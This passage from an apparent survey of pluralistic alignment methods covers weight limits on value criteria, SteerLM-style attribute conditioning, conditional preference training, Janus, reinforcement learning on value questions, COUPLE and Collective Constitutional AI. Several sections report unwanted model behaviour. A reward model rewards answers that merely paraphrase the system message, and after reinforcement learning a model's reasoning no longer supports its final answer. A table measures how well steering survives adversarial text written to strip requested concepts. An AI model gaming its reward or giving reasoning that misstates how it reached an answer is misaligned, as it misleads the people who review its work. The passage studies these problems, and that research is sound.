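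Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that whatever principles a constitution lists, someone must still decide which features of a case matter and which principle comes first. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, in which applying a text is part of working out what it requires. He says annotators and AI systems should record why they let one principle override another, so that outsiders can review the decision.

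### Stating priorities

A community can narrow the gap by adding limits on the weights. In the taxi example, it is not enough for the organisation to say that access matters more than traffic, because B still wins if access has a weight of 0.55. If the organisation says that access counts at least twice as much as traffic, access has a weight of at least two thirds, and A wins under every permitted weighting.

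Pan and colleagues tested such limits on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0 per cent of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring every criterion to have a weight between 20 and 40 per cent raised this to 80.5 per cent. The additional verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice more often, 3.9 per cent of the time compared with 0.9 per cent for the Pareto verdicts.

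Limits on the weights can also protect a principle. When the researchers let the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety take up to 55 per cent of the weight, the rule no longer picked a winner in any of the 238 cases where an answer won on the other three criteria but lost on that one. The organisation could use the same method to keep several minor advantages from outweighing access. An absolute veto would need a separate rule, because with weights a large enough advantage on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another.

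Members who cannot put their priorities into numbers could judge a few example conflicts instead. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people from MultiPref, using up to four earlier choices from each person to narrow down the weights. This settled 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons, but where the person had an overall preference, the new verdicts contradicted it 15 per cent of the time.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to the idea of finding the right weights. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality cannot be measured on a common scale. On this view, an instruction to be helpful and harmless contains a conflict that it does not resolve, and no correct weighting exists. A community can accept this and still set priorities, much as a parliament passes a budget without claiming to have measured the worth of schools against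 roads. The objection is still a reason not to present the weights as a fact about what members value, and not to fix them permanently. Spizzirri directs his own criticism at specifications that people can no longer revise.

### Borrowing from the law

Courts face the same difficulty, and He and colleagues list some of the courts' solutions. Some laws outrank others, earlier decisions bind later ones, and judges follow conventions for reading unclear texts. The researchers turned 12 such conventions into instructions, including one to read a rule narrowly and one to read it broadly, and tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Model judges with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the conventions reduced disagreement on some rules, but just a few reduced it on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

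However, judges can be consistent if they all read a principle narrowly or if they all read it broadly, and the two readings can produce opposite verdicts on the same case. The organisation would therefore have to choose the convention for reading a principle as carefully as the principle itself.

Decided cases may be easier for members to supply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a court that finds no answer in rules or precedents weighs the competing interests and gives its reasons, which sets a precedent for later courts. The organisation could likewise rule that a taxi may enter to collect a passenger who cannot walk far but may not wait there for customers, and add the reason to the judge's prompt. The legal theorist Ronald Dworkin, on whom Caputo draws, thought that judges should look for the principles that best justify past decisions. Two precedents can still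 support different rulings, and a judge that must decide which is more similar to the new case again exercises discretion.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge could also decline to choose and send the case to a person. HUMAINE offers some evidence that reviewing undecided cases is a good use of human effort. A rule that weighted all four criteria equally issued 26,710 verdicts, of which 487 went against a clear human preference. The limits of 20 to 40 per cent would have left 2,222 of those verdicts undecided. These were about 8 per cent of the total but included 54 per cent of the errors.

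Abstention is harder to preserve in training. If the developer records an undecided pair as 50 per cent for each answer, the reward model learns that the two are equally good, which the organisation never said. If the developer leaves the pair out, the reward model will still score both answers using what it learned from other comparisons, and the policy will learn to prefer the higher-scoring one.

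## Training on attribute scores: SteerLM and its successors

Attribute conditioning trains a model to write answers that fit a given set of scores. The developer first scores every answer separately on several named attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. Users then put the scores they want in the prompt, so one model can in principle serve people who want different things. This lets users settle the trade-off between access and traffic when they use the model, whereas a judge that compares two answers has to settle it before training begins or leave the pair undecided.

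### The four steps of SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, developed this approach at the chip company NVIDIA as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a language model to predict scores. They took answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of rated conversations, and kept seven of its ratings: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9.
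2. The predictor scores a larger set of answers, including about 349,000 conversations from an Anthropic dataset that had no such ratings.
3. Another model learns to write each answer after reading the prompt and the answer's scores.
4. That model writes several new answers to each prompt, with the quality target set to 9 and the other targets taken from combinations found in the data. The predictor scores the new answers, and the model trains on them as well.

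A training example for the third step has three parts. The scores below are the paper's own sample, and the answer is invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What's a good way to spend a day? |
| Scores | quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9, creativity:0, violence:0, helpfulness:5, not_appropriate:0 |
| Answer | Sleep until noon and tell everyone it was research. |

The model learns to predict the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one example is

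−Σ_t log Q(y_t | a, x, y_<t).

Here x is the prompt, a is the list of scores, y_t is the token at position t in the answer, y_<t is everything before it, and Q is the probability the model assigns. The loss is high when the model gives the actual answer a low probability. To train the predictor, Dong and colleagues put the answer before the scores and counted only errors in the scores.

SteerLM lets developers train a model on bad answers as well as good ones. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate the bad answers, but SteerLM labels each one with a low quality score, so the model learns to write that way only when the prompt specifies a low score.

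After training, Dong and colleagues gave the model the same prompt with different humour targets.

| Humour target | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A long list of activities |
| 6 | The list, plus a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed on time |
| 9 | A cheesy line: "By spending it with you, of course!" |

When asked to tell a joke, the model told one with the target set to 9, but with the target at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. The target changed the model's stated abilities as well as its tone.

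### Early results

Dong and colleagues mainly tested whether SteerLM gave good answers. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 questions, and the version with 43 billion parameters earned 104 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's total. Twelve volunteers also preferred it, by a margin equivalent to winning 59 per cent of comparisons. These were strong results for 2023, although SteerLM's answers were about 60 per cent longer than ChatGPT's and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Most of the improvement came from training on attribute scores. A model trained on the Open Assistant conversations without scores reached only 80 per cent of ChatGPT's total, and adding the human ratings raised this to 96.

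The paper contains much less evidence that the targets control the answers. Apart from the two humour prompts, Dong and colleagues tried four toxicity targets on 100 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke inappropriate replies. An automatic classifier rated the answers from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.063 at a target of 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. It rose with the target, but only slightly, even at the maximum of 9. The classifier's scale also differs from SteerLM's, so the test cannot show whether an answer requested at 6 would be rated 6 on SteerLM's scale.

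When users don't specify target scores, someone else has to choose them. In their main tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. They also suggest letting users control only some attributes, since a malicious user could request toxic or violent answers.

*HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 with a new dataset of rated answers. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models to write the answers and at least three annotators for each instead of one. On a standard test of choosing the better answer, a Llama 3 reward model scored 66 per cent when trained on HelpSteer and 89 per cent when the same model was trained on HelpSteer2 instead.

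### Why a requested score may not be reached

SteerLM's loss measures only how well the model predicts existing answers, not whether the answers it writes match the scores in its prompt. For example, if the model receives a humour target of 9 and writes an answer that the predictor would score as 4, the loss does not penalise the difference.

The fourth step uses the model's own answers, but it does not penalise a miss either. If the model aims for quality 9 and the predictor gives the answer a 5, the researchers label the example as a 5. The model then gets another accurately labelled example of a 5, but it does not learn directly that it should have written something better.

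Rare combinations of attribute scores make this worse. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, but the training data contained only about 400,000 conversations, so most combinations cannot have appeared in it. The model has to generalize to them from similar ones.

Attributes can also be hard to separate. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so a model trained on this data has very few examples of correct but unhelpful answers. Verbosity is easier to control independently because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06.

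### The target in SteerLM 2.0

Wang, Dong and colleagues tried to make the scores more binding in SteerLM 2.0. They first defined how often an ideal model would give each answer:

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y) P(y|x).

The last term is the probability that an ordinary model, which receives no scores, gives answer y to prompt x. The term before it is the probability that answer y deserves the requested scores a. The sign ∝ means the products must be rescaled to add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule, a standard way to update probabilities on new information.

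Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability from the ordinary model | Probability of deserving the requested scores | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Answer 3 fits the requested scores best, but answer 2 becomes the most likely because the ordinary model rarely writes answer 3. The formula therefore keeps the new model fairly close to the ordinary one.

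It also means that even a perfect SteerLM 2.0 model can give an answer that doesn't have the requested scores. The ordinary model would give an answer with those scores 30 per cent of the time. Under the target probabilities, this rises to 54 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9).

The formula's output doesn't show when a request is nearly impossible. If the three answers had probabilities of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 of deserving the scores, rescaling would still produce 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but the model's answers would match the request only about half of one per cent of the time.

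Training brings the model Q closer to this target by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This amounts to minimising

−E[log Q(y|a,x)], with y drawn from P(y|a,x).

The loss has the same form as the original one, except that the answers now come from the ideal distribution instead of a fixed dataset. Since nobody can draw answers from that distribution directly, the researchers draw ten from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and give each a weight:

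w_i = P(a|x,y_i) P(y_i|x) / Q′(y_i|a,x).

They rescale the weights to add up to one and call the results w′_i. They also compute b_i = Q(y_i|a,x) / Q′(y_i|a,x), which they rescale in the same way to get b′_i. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the model, is approximately

−Σ_i (w′_i − b′_i) ∇ log Q(y_i|a,x).

Training makes an answer more likely if w′_i is larger than b′_i and less likely if w′_i is smaller. Suppose Q′ gives the three answers equal probability and produces each once. The weights are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and every b′_i starts at one third. Answer 2 becomes more likely and answer 1 less likely. Answer 3 becomes slightly less likely, because its target of 0.3 is just below one third.

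The paper does not show that this solves the original problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues wanted good answers in general, so they requested only one combination of scores in training: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28 after two rounds of SteerLM 2.0, but scores on two other helpfulness tests did not improve. None of these tests checks whether a model gives shorter answers when asked for verbosity 1 than when asked for verbosity 3, or whether the answers' other attributes stay the same.

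### Requesting weights instead of scores

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also puts scores in the prompt, but a formula calculates them from weights that users choose. Users divide a total weight of one among the attributes according to how much each matters to them. With N attributes, any attribute with a weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum target score. For a lower weight w, the target is a fraction Nw of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

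Suppose the targets run from −4 to 4, roughly the range in the paper, and a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness a weight of 0.3. The helpfulness target is then 4, the maximum. The harmlessness target is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the way from −4 to 4, which is 0.8.

Yang and colleagues took their scores from existing reward models and rescaled them so that the average answer in the data gets 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Almost no real answer gets a 4, so the target serves more to adjust how strongly the model shows an attribute than to set a score it is expected to reach. In a test with one attribute at a time, answers to higher targets did get higher scores, but this doesn't show that each target produces the score it specifies.

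Rewards-in-Context trained Llama 2 on scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These attributes compete to some extent, since models trained by reinforcement learning on only one of them did well on that one and worse on the others. With equal weights on the three attributes, Rewards-in-Context gave more balanced results than the alternatives. It also needed only one model, which took about 153 GPU hours to train. Training five models by reinforcement learning, one for each of five sets of weights, took 1,477 GPU hours.

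Yang and colleagues had few answers in their data that scored near the best available on two attributes at once, so they had the partly trained model write 20,000 more answers. They set every target but one to the maximum and chose the remaining one at random. They then trained on the answers that reached a threshold on at least one attribute. This improved the trade-offs that the model could offer. However, because an answer had to score well on only one attribute to be kept, the new data did not necessarily contain many answers that were strong on two.

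The method adds examples only where scores are high, on the assumption that everyone wants as much of each attribute as possible. That is reasonable for helpfulness but would be a poor assumption for deference to authority, which some communities want more of and others less.

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Directional Preference Alignment, which lets users ask for less of an attribute. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that a SteerLM user can request something impossible, such as a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, and that the model may then respond unpredictably. So they replace the target scores with a direction, a list of numbers whose squares add up to one. An answer's reward is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by the matching number.

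For example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. Suppose a long summary scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, while a short one scores 60 and 30. The long summary's reward is 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20, and the short one's is 0.8 × 60 − 0.6 × 30 = 30. A user who cared only about helpfulness would use the direction (1, 0), which would give the long summary a reward of 70 and the short one 60.

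To train the model, the researchers draw prompts and directions at random. The model writes several answers for each, a reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest reward becomes a training example with its direction in the prompt. They repeat this over several rounds. Some answer always has the highest reward, so a direction can't be impossible to satisfy, as a target can. But if all the summaries the model writes are long, the one with the highest reward will be long too, so a combination that the model rarely produces may take many rounds to appear, if it appears at all.

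Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and verbosity. They report that changing the direction controlled the trade-off between the two, and that the answers remained competitive in quality with those from a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is useful evidence about correlated attributes, because models trained only for helpfulness often become wordy.

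A direction cannot specify a moderate amount of an attribute, though. Suppose one answer about car-free streets scores 0.9 for access and 0.1 for less traffic, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. Whatever positive weights a city chooses, one of the extreme answers will have a higher weighted score than the compromise. If the city instead sets a target of 0.5 on each attribute, the compromise will be by far the closest. A city that wants an answer between two positions may therefore need targets, even if some of them prove unreachable.

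### Written feedback and built-in controls

Written comments can replace scores. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes training a model on answers paired with written feedback. For the dialogue experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the feedback. A comment can directly describe an unusual combination of attributes, such as "brief, but covers both sides", but the model still needs examples to learn what such a comment means.

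In the dialogue experiments, the model trained on comments stayed fairly close to the model it started from. A SteerLM model drifted a long way and reached a very high perplexity, meaning its text was highly improbable by the standard used, which is often a sign of unnatural writing. However, this was the paper's own version of SteerLM, which obtained its ratings and training answers differently from the original, so the comparison is weak evidence against SteerLM itself. It also measures only drift, not whether the answers fitted the comments or whether a comment about one attribute left the others unchanged.

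All these methods add control after a model has learned to write. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead built control into pretraining, the first stage of training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject or style. They cut the training documents into short segments and recorded which features were active in each. After removing unclear features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 labels.

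Castillo and colleagues trained their model, Mancelle-3B, to predict the text of a segment while giving it some of the segment's labels, including a few for features that were absent. The model read the labels through a separate channel that the text could not change. They also spliced pieces of documents together, so that the preceding text was a less reliable guide and the model had to rely more on the labels.

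For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Pythia, an older model of similar size. They trained one to follow a list of the same labels with levels, in the style of SteerLM, and the other to follow an instruction in words. In ordinary use, the first copy followed requests for a concept less strongly than Mancelle. The second followed them more strongly than Mancelle, although the researchers note that the comparison favoured this copy. The results changed when the prompt also included text designed to remove the requested concept from the answer.

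| Model and control | Concept score kept after an automatic search for such text (per cent) | Concepts removed by a model trained to write such text |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels fitted to examples | 92 | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, labels chosen from a description | 88 | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in words | 85 | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style list | 73 | 11 of 33 |

This matters to a developer who has promised a community that its priorities will hold whatever a user types. The protection depends on users being unable to write directly to the model's internals, because attacks that did so removed most of the steering. Mancelle was also a weak model overall, scoring 35 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 39 for the first fine-tuned version of Pythia and 57 for Qwen2.5-3B.

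The tests scored whether a concept was present, from 0 to 2, but not whether it matched a requested level. At the setting that best balanced concept and fluency, Mancelle averaged about 1.3 with labels fitted to examples, so the concept was often weak or missing. Raising the strength further can make a model less fluent. Castillo and colleagues requested only one concept at a time, so their tests don't show what happens when a request combines two concepts that rarely occur together.

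Their list of labels could also be a problem for a small community. The researchers dropped features found in fewer than one in 100,000 segments, then chose the groups that covered the training text best. A concept that is central to a few thousand people might have no label of its own, and the model would have to approximate it with more common ones. Even for ordinary concepts, the labels chosen from a one-sentence description had a similarity of 0.41 to the labels fitted from examples, where 1 is a perfect match.

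### From verbosity to moral and political values

Toxicity and harmlessness are the attributes in these experiments closest to moral values. SteerLM's toxicity target had a small effect, and Rewards-in-Context could trade harmlessness against helpfulness. But most people want less toxicity and less harm, so these attributes provide little evidence about values that some communities want more of and others want less of. None of the experiments asked a model for, say, high loyalty or low deference to authority and then had people who hold those values check the answers.

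Adams and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since their judge was less accurate on moral values than on HelpSteer2's attributes. SteerLM and its successors need a predictor to label their training data, so a predictor that scores loyalty badly would teach the model a distorted idea of loyalty.

Attribute scores will probably work less well for values, partly because of how developers clean the ratings. Dong and colleagues say their predictor helps smooth out differences between strict and lenient annotators. When an answer in HelpSteer2 had more than three ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the three that agreed most. They also removed answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Altogether they excluded about half of all annotations. This makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear guidelines. But if annotators disagree because they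 have different ideas of fairness, this filtering removes the minority's views. The remaining scores look more reliable, but a request for "fairness: 9" will mean fairness as the majority understands it.

Even on style, HelpSteer2's annotators agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their final agreement was 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. A developer can also check verbosity by counting words, but there is no similar check on whether an answer shows the right amount of respect for tradition.

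Values are also likely to be correlated in the training data. If answers that express strong religious faith also tend to support strict immigration rules, a model may learn to produce both when the prompt requests only faith. A religious community that favours open borders would then be asking for a rare combination, like a correct but unhelpful answer in HelpSteer2. The model would need extra training examples that express one view without the other. Yang and colleagues' method could generate these only if the model could already write them and the scorer could recognise them.

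A developer could avoid averaging over different meanings by giving each community its own attribute. The disability organisation's members would rate answers for access, the residents' association would rate the same answers separately, and the model would learn two scores instead of one. To test this, the developer could request several levels of each score, have the members rate the new answers without knowing which level was requested, and check whether any other attribute had changed. Separate attributes would be expensive, because each community would have to rate enough answers to train a predictor.

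## Training one model to follow value statements in its prompt

Developers can also train a model to follow value statements written in ordinary words instead of scores, so that it answers the same question differently for the disability organisation and the residents' association. Unlike in SALMON, where only the reward model received the principles, the assistant also receives them, so a new community can supply new text without a new training run.

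The general recipe has five steps:

1. Draw a question and a value profile.
2. Have a language model write at least two answers.
3. Have a judge choose the answer that fits the profile better.
4. Save the profile, the question and both answers as one training example, then repeat with other profiles.
5. Train the model to prefer the chosen answer when its prompt contains that profile and that question.

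*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how to get two examples with opposite labels from each pair of answers, as Jia and colleagues did when training their judge. The system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) determines which answer is labeled as chosen.

### The conditional preference loss

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the pairs. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this removes the need for a separate reward model. With a value statement added, the loss for one example is

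−log σ( β log [π(y_w|s,x) / π_ref(y_w|s,x)] − β log [π(y_l|s,x) / π_ref(y_l|s,x)] ).

Here x is the question, s is the value statement, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this training. σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the function that standard reward models apply to score gaps, and β controls how far the model can move from the reference. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard loss, which is the same formula without s.

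The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one.

### What a model learns without the profile

Suppose the training data contains the same two answers about car-free streets many times, one allowing taxis (A) and one banning them (B), with labels from different communities. If the prompts leave out the value statements, the model has to fit all the labels with one pair of probabilities. The loss is lowest when the model's odds of A against B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of labels that favour A. The table uses a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

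| Labels favouring A (per cent) | Odds of A multiplied by | Resulting share of A (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 88 |
| 60 | 58 | 98 |

When 60 per cent of the labels favour one answer, the trained model therefore gives that answer almost every time, and the residents' association almost never gets the answer it wants. If the labels are evenly split, the model keeps whatever leaning it had before training. These figures assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training may not do.

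Adding the value statement to the prompt removes the conflict, as it does for a reward model. But training does little to teach the model to use the statement if nearly all the statements in the data support the same answer.

### Tailored system messages

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an early model of this kind for *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They had noticed that open models were bad at following unfamiliar system messages (system prompts), and suspected this was because developers had trained those models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

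The Multifaceted Collection dataset contains about 66,000 requests. For each one, GPT-4-Turbo wrote three sets of preferences about style, the user's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to match. For example, one user wants a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings, and the system message specifies help suited to someone who knows basic programming, with more than one solution.

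For preference training, the researchers treated the answer written for a given system message as the chosen one and an answer written for another message as the rejected one. This saved the work of having a judge compare the answers, but it assumes that GPT-4-Turbo followed each message.

The researchers mainly trained Mistral-7B to imitate the answers and named the result Janus. They also trained versions on other data. GPT-4-Turbo then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each version's answers fitted 921 new system messages.

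| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no system message | 3.88 |
| Generally helpful answers, generic system messages | 3.87 |
| Tailored answers, no system message | 4.01 |
| Tailored answers with their system messages | 4.17 |

Nearly half of the improvement from 3.88 to 4.17 came from the tailored answers alone, without the preferences they were tailored to. This suggests that the test partly measures general answer quality. The researchers also removed the system messages at test time, which left Janus with no information about the preferences, and its score fell only slightly. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the values in its prompt.

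Adding preference training modestly raised the score of a version trained on a third of the data, from 4.14 to 4.24.

The researchers also trained a reward model, which at first gave high scores to answers that only paraphrased the system message. An assistant trained on those scores might tell the disability organisation that access matters without giving it any useful information about taxis. Training the reward model further on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness prevented this.

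### Rewarding correct answers

Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a model has followed a perspective. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) used two datasets of such questions.

Value Kaleidoscope contains 31,000 situations, such as stealing food to feed orphans. The model has to predict whether a given value, such as the right to life, supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American surveys. The model has to pick the most common answer within a given group, such as liberals.

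The researchers compared several ways of using chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope (per cent) | OpinionQA (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on request, no extra training | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Training on correct answers only | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Training on the dataset's own explanations | 78.7 | not available |
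| Training on explanations written by GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 72.3 |

During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, with no credit for the reasoning. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the answer against the dataset.

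The trained model also did better than GPT-4.1 without extra training, which scored 76.5 and 66.3 per cent. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models, reached 63.3 per cent on Value Kaleidoscope, but it doesn't need labelled examples from the dataset. Reinforcement learning helped less consistently with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. On OpinionQA, it beat training on correct answers by 4.6 percentage points with Llama but only 0.8 with Qwen.

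Reinforcement learning also needed fewer examples. With Llama, it matched the other training methods using 10 to 20 per cent of the data on Value Kaleidoscope and 25 to 30 per cent on OpinionQA. This could help a small community that can label only a few hundred cases, although 10 per cent of Value Kaleidoscope's 174,000 training examples is still 17,400.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

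A community might want to read a model's reasoning to check how it applied their values. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan tested whether the reasoning matched the answer. They showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question and the model's reasoning, but not the value or group, and asked it to pick the answer that the reasoning supported. They called the reasoning faithful if Claude picked the same answer as the model.

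| Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope (per cent faithful) | OpinionQA (per cent faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.3 | 70.3 |

The model's reasoning was much less faithful after reinforcement learning than after training on written explanations. However, it was less faithful than the untrained model's reasoning only on OpinionQA.

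Zhang, McKeown and Muresan argue that the reasoning only appears less faithful because it considers more than one side. Claude often chose "either" when it disagreed with the model on Value Kaleidoscope. The researchers read 20 of these cases, and all contained phrases such as "on the other hand".

A less favourable explanation is that the training rewarded only the final answer, so nothing required the reasoning to lead to it. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The model had to say whether autonomy supports diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. It reasoned that the person had not agreed to die, concluded that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", and then correctly answered that autonomy opposes it.

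Even reasoning that passes this test may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Rewriting an answer to fit a profile

The recipe needs at least one answer that fits each profile, and a model may rarely write one for an unusual combination of values. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, produce such answers by revising existing ones. Their profiles give each value a priority from 1 to 5, usually for ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Their method, COUPLE, has three steps:

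1. A language model extracts the main ideas from an existing answer and infers the priority that the answer gives to each value.
2. If these priorities are too far from the requested ones, the method replaces them with the requested ones.
3. The language model works out what ideas the new priorities would have led to, taking into account which values conflict and which matter more. It then rewrites the answer around those ideas and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

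The paper's example question is whether to abandon school uniforms. The original answer defends uniforms because they preserve tradition and discipline. The requested profile gives self-direction a 5 and hedonism a 4. The new answer supports free choice of clothes, mainly because it lets students explore their identity, and mentions comfort as an added benefit.

Guo and colleagues describe this as counterfactual reasoning because it involves working out what the answer would have been if the values had been different. They represent the links from values to ideas to answers as a causal model, but they carry out every step by prompting language models. The causal model therefore organises the prompts, and its links are not measured effects.

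Without any training, COUPLE followed profiles better than a prompt that only listed the values and their priorities. On questions about public issues, the correlation between requested and measured priorities rose from 0.62 to 0.78 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.71 to 0.80 with DeepSeek-R1. A general technique that drafts several answers and refines the best one reached 0.75 with GPT-4.1-mini, so most of that model's gain didn't require COUPLE's causal steps.

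Small models were less able to carry out the steps, so Guo and colleagues used a stronger model to write training examples for them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.40 when the prompt listed the values, 0.48 after training on the rewritten answers, and 0.58 after training on both the answers and the reasoning behind them. In the previous study, by contrast, training on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning made answers less accurate. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan suspected that the long reasoning had contributed more to the loss than the few tokens of the final answer. This would be less of a problem for Guo and colleagues, whose answers are several sentences long.

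The priorities are ambiguous because a 1 has two meanings. In a profile, it means that a value is "not important at all", but in the scoring criteria for answers, it means that the answer opposes the value. An answer that doesn't mention the value gets a 2. A community that is indifferent to tradition could therefore get answers that argue against it.

### Value systems absent from training

None of these studies kept a whole value system out of a model's training and then tested the trained model on it.

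Lee, Park and colleagues came closest in intention, since they had GPT-4-Turbo write new preferences for the test. They confirmed that the new system messages shared little wording with the old ones, but two messages can express the same preference in different words. The new messages also covered the same four subjects as the old ones. Most of the 107 hand-written preferences behind the dataset are about tone, format, expertise and the like, so the test gives little evidence about moral or political views.

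Zhang, McKeown and Muresan used different questions for training and testing, but did not report holding out any values or groups. Their results show that a model trained on liberals' views can predict liberals' answers to new questions, but not that it could predict the answers of a group it had not been trained on.

Guo and colleagues tested 15 profiles, ten for countries and five for clusters of survey respondents, and wrote training examples for each. The untrained version of COUPLE had seen none of these profiles, so its results are better evidence on unfamiliar values. However, those results depend on a strong model's existing ability to follow instructions.

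The studies also differ in who graded the answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote Janus's training answers, the test messages, the reference answers and the scoring guides, and then gave the scores. Janus could therefore score well by matching GPT-4-Turbo's interpretation of a preference. Human reviewers found that about 24 per cent of the test's reference answers followed the user's request but not the system message. If the training answers had a similar fault, many of them would have trained Janus to disregard its system message.

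People also compared Janus with other models, using scoring guides written by GPT-4-Turbo. They judged Janus's answer better than GPT-4's, or both answers good, 66 per cent of the time. Using human judges partly protects the result from a model judge's bias towards its own style, but not from a scoring guide that misrepresents a preference.

OpinionQA avoids this problem because its correct answers come from survey responses and no judge grades the model. But only the group's most common answer counts as correct, so the training penalises the model for giving the view of a minority within the group. The model also only has to pick an option, whereas a fair and useful written answer for the same group is harder to produce and harder for a program to check.

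In COUPLE's evaluation, GPT-4o-mini graded answers written by other models. Its scores matched human scores exactly more than 80 per cent of the time. However, it used the same kind of scoring criteria that COUPLE uses to revise its answers, which gives COUPLE an advantage over methods that don't use them. Three annotators with a background in psychology provided a more independent check on 200 answers from the untrained version. They preferred COUPLE in 64 per cent of comparisons and the prompt that listed the values in 10 per cent. The researchers reported no similar comparison for the small models they had trained.

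## Training separate models on different constitutions

Developers can also train a separate model for each constitution, so that users get their community's values without stating them in a prompt. Training separate models is worthwhile only if they behave differently. To test this, researchers have to change only the constitution between training runs, as Bell and colleagues did with their two copies of Mistral-7B.

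### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a constitution drawn from the public with the one Anthropic then used for Claude. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and location. They accepted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements during a pilot.

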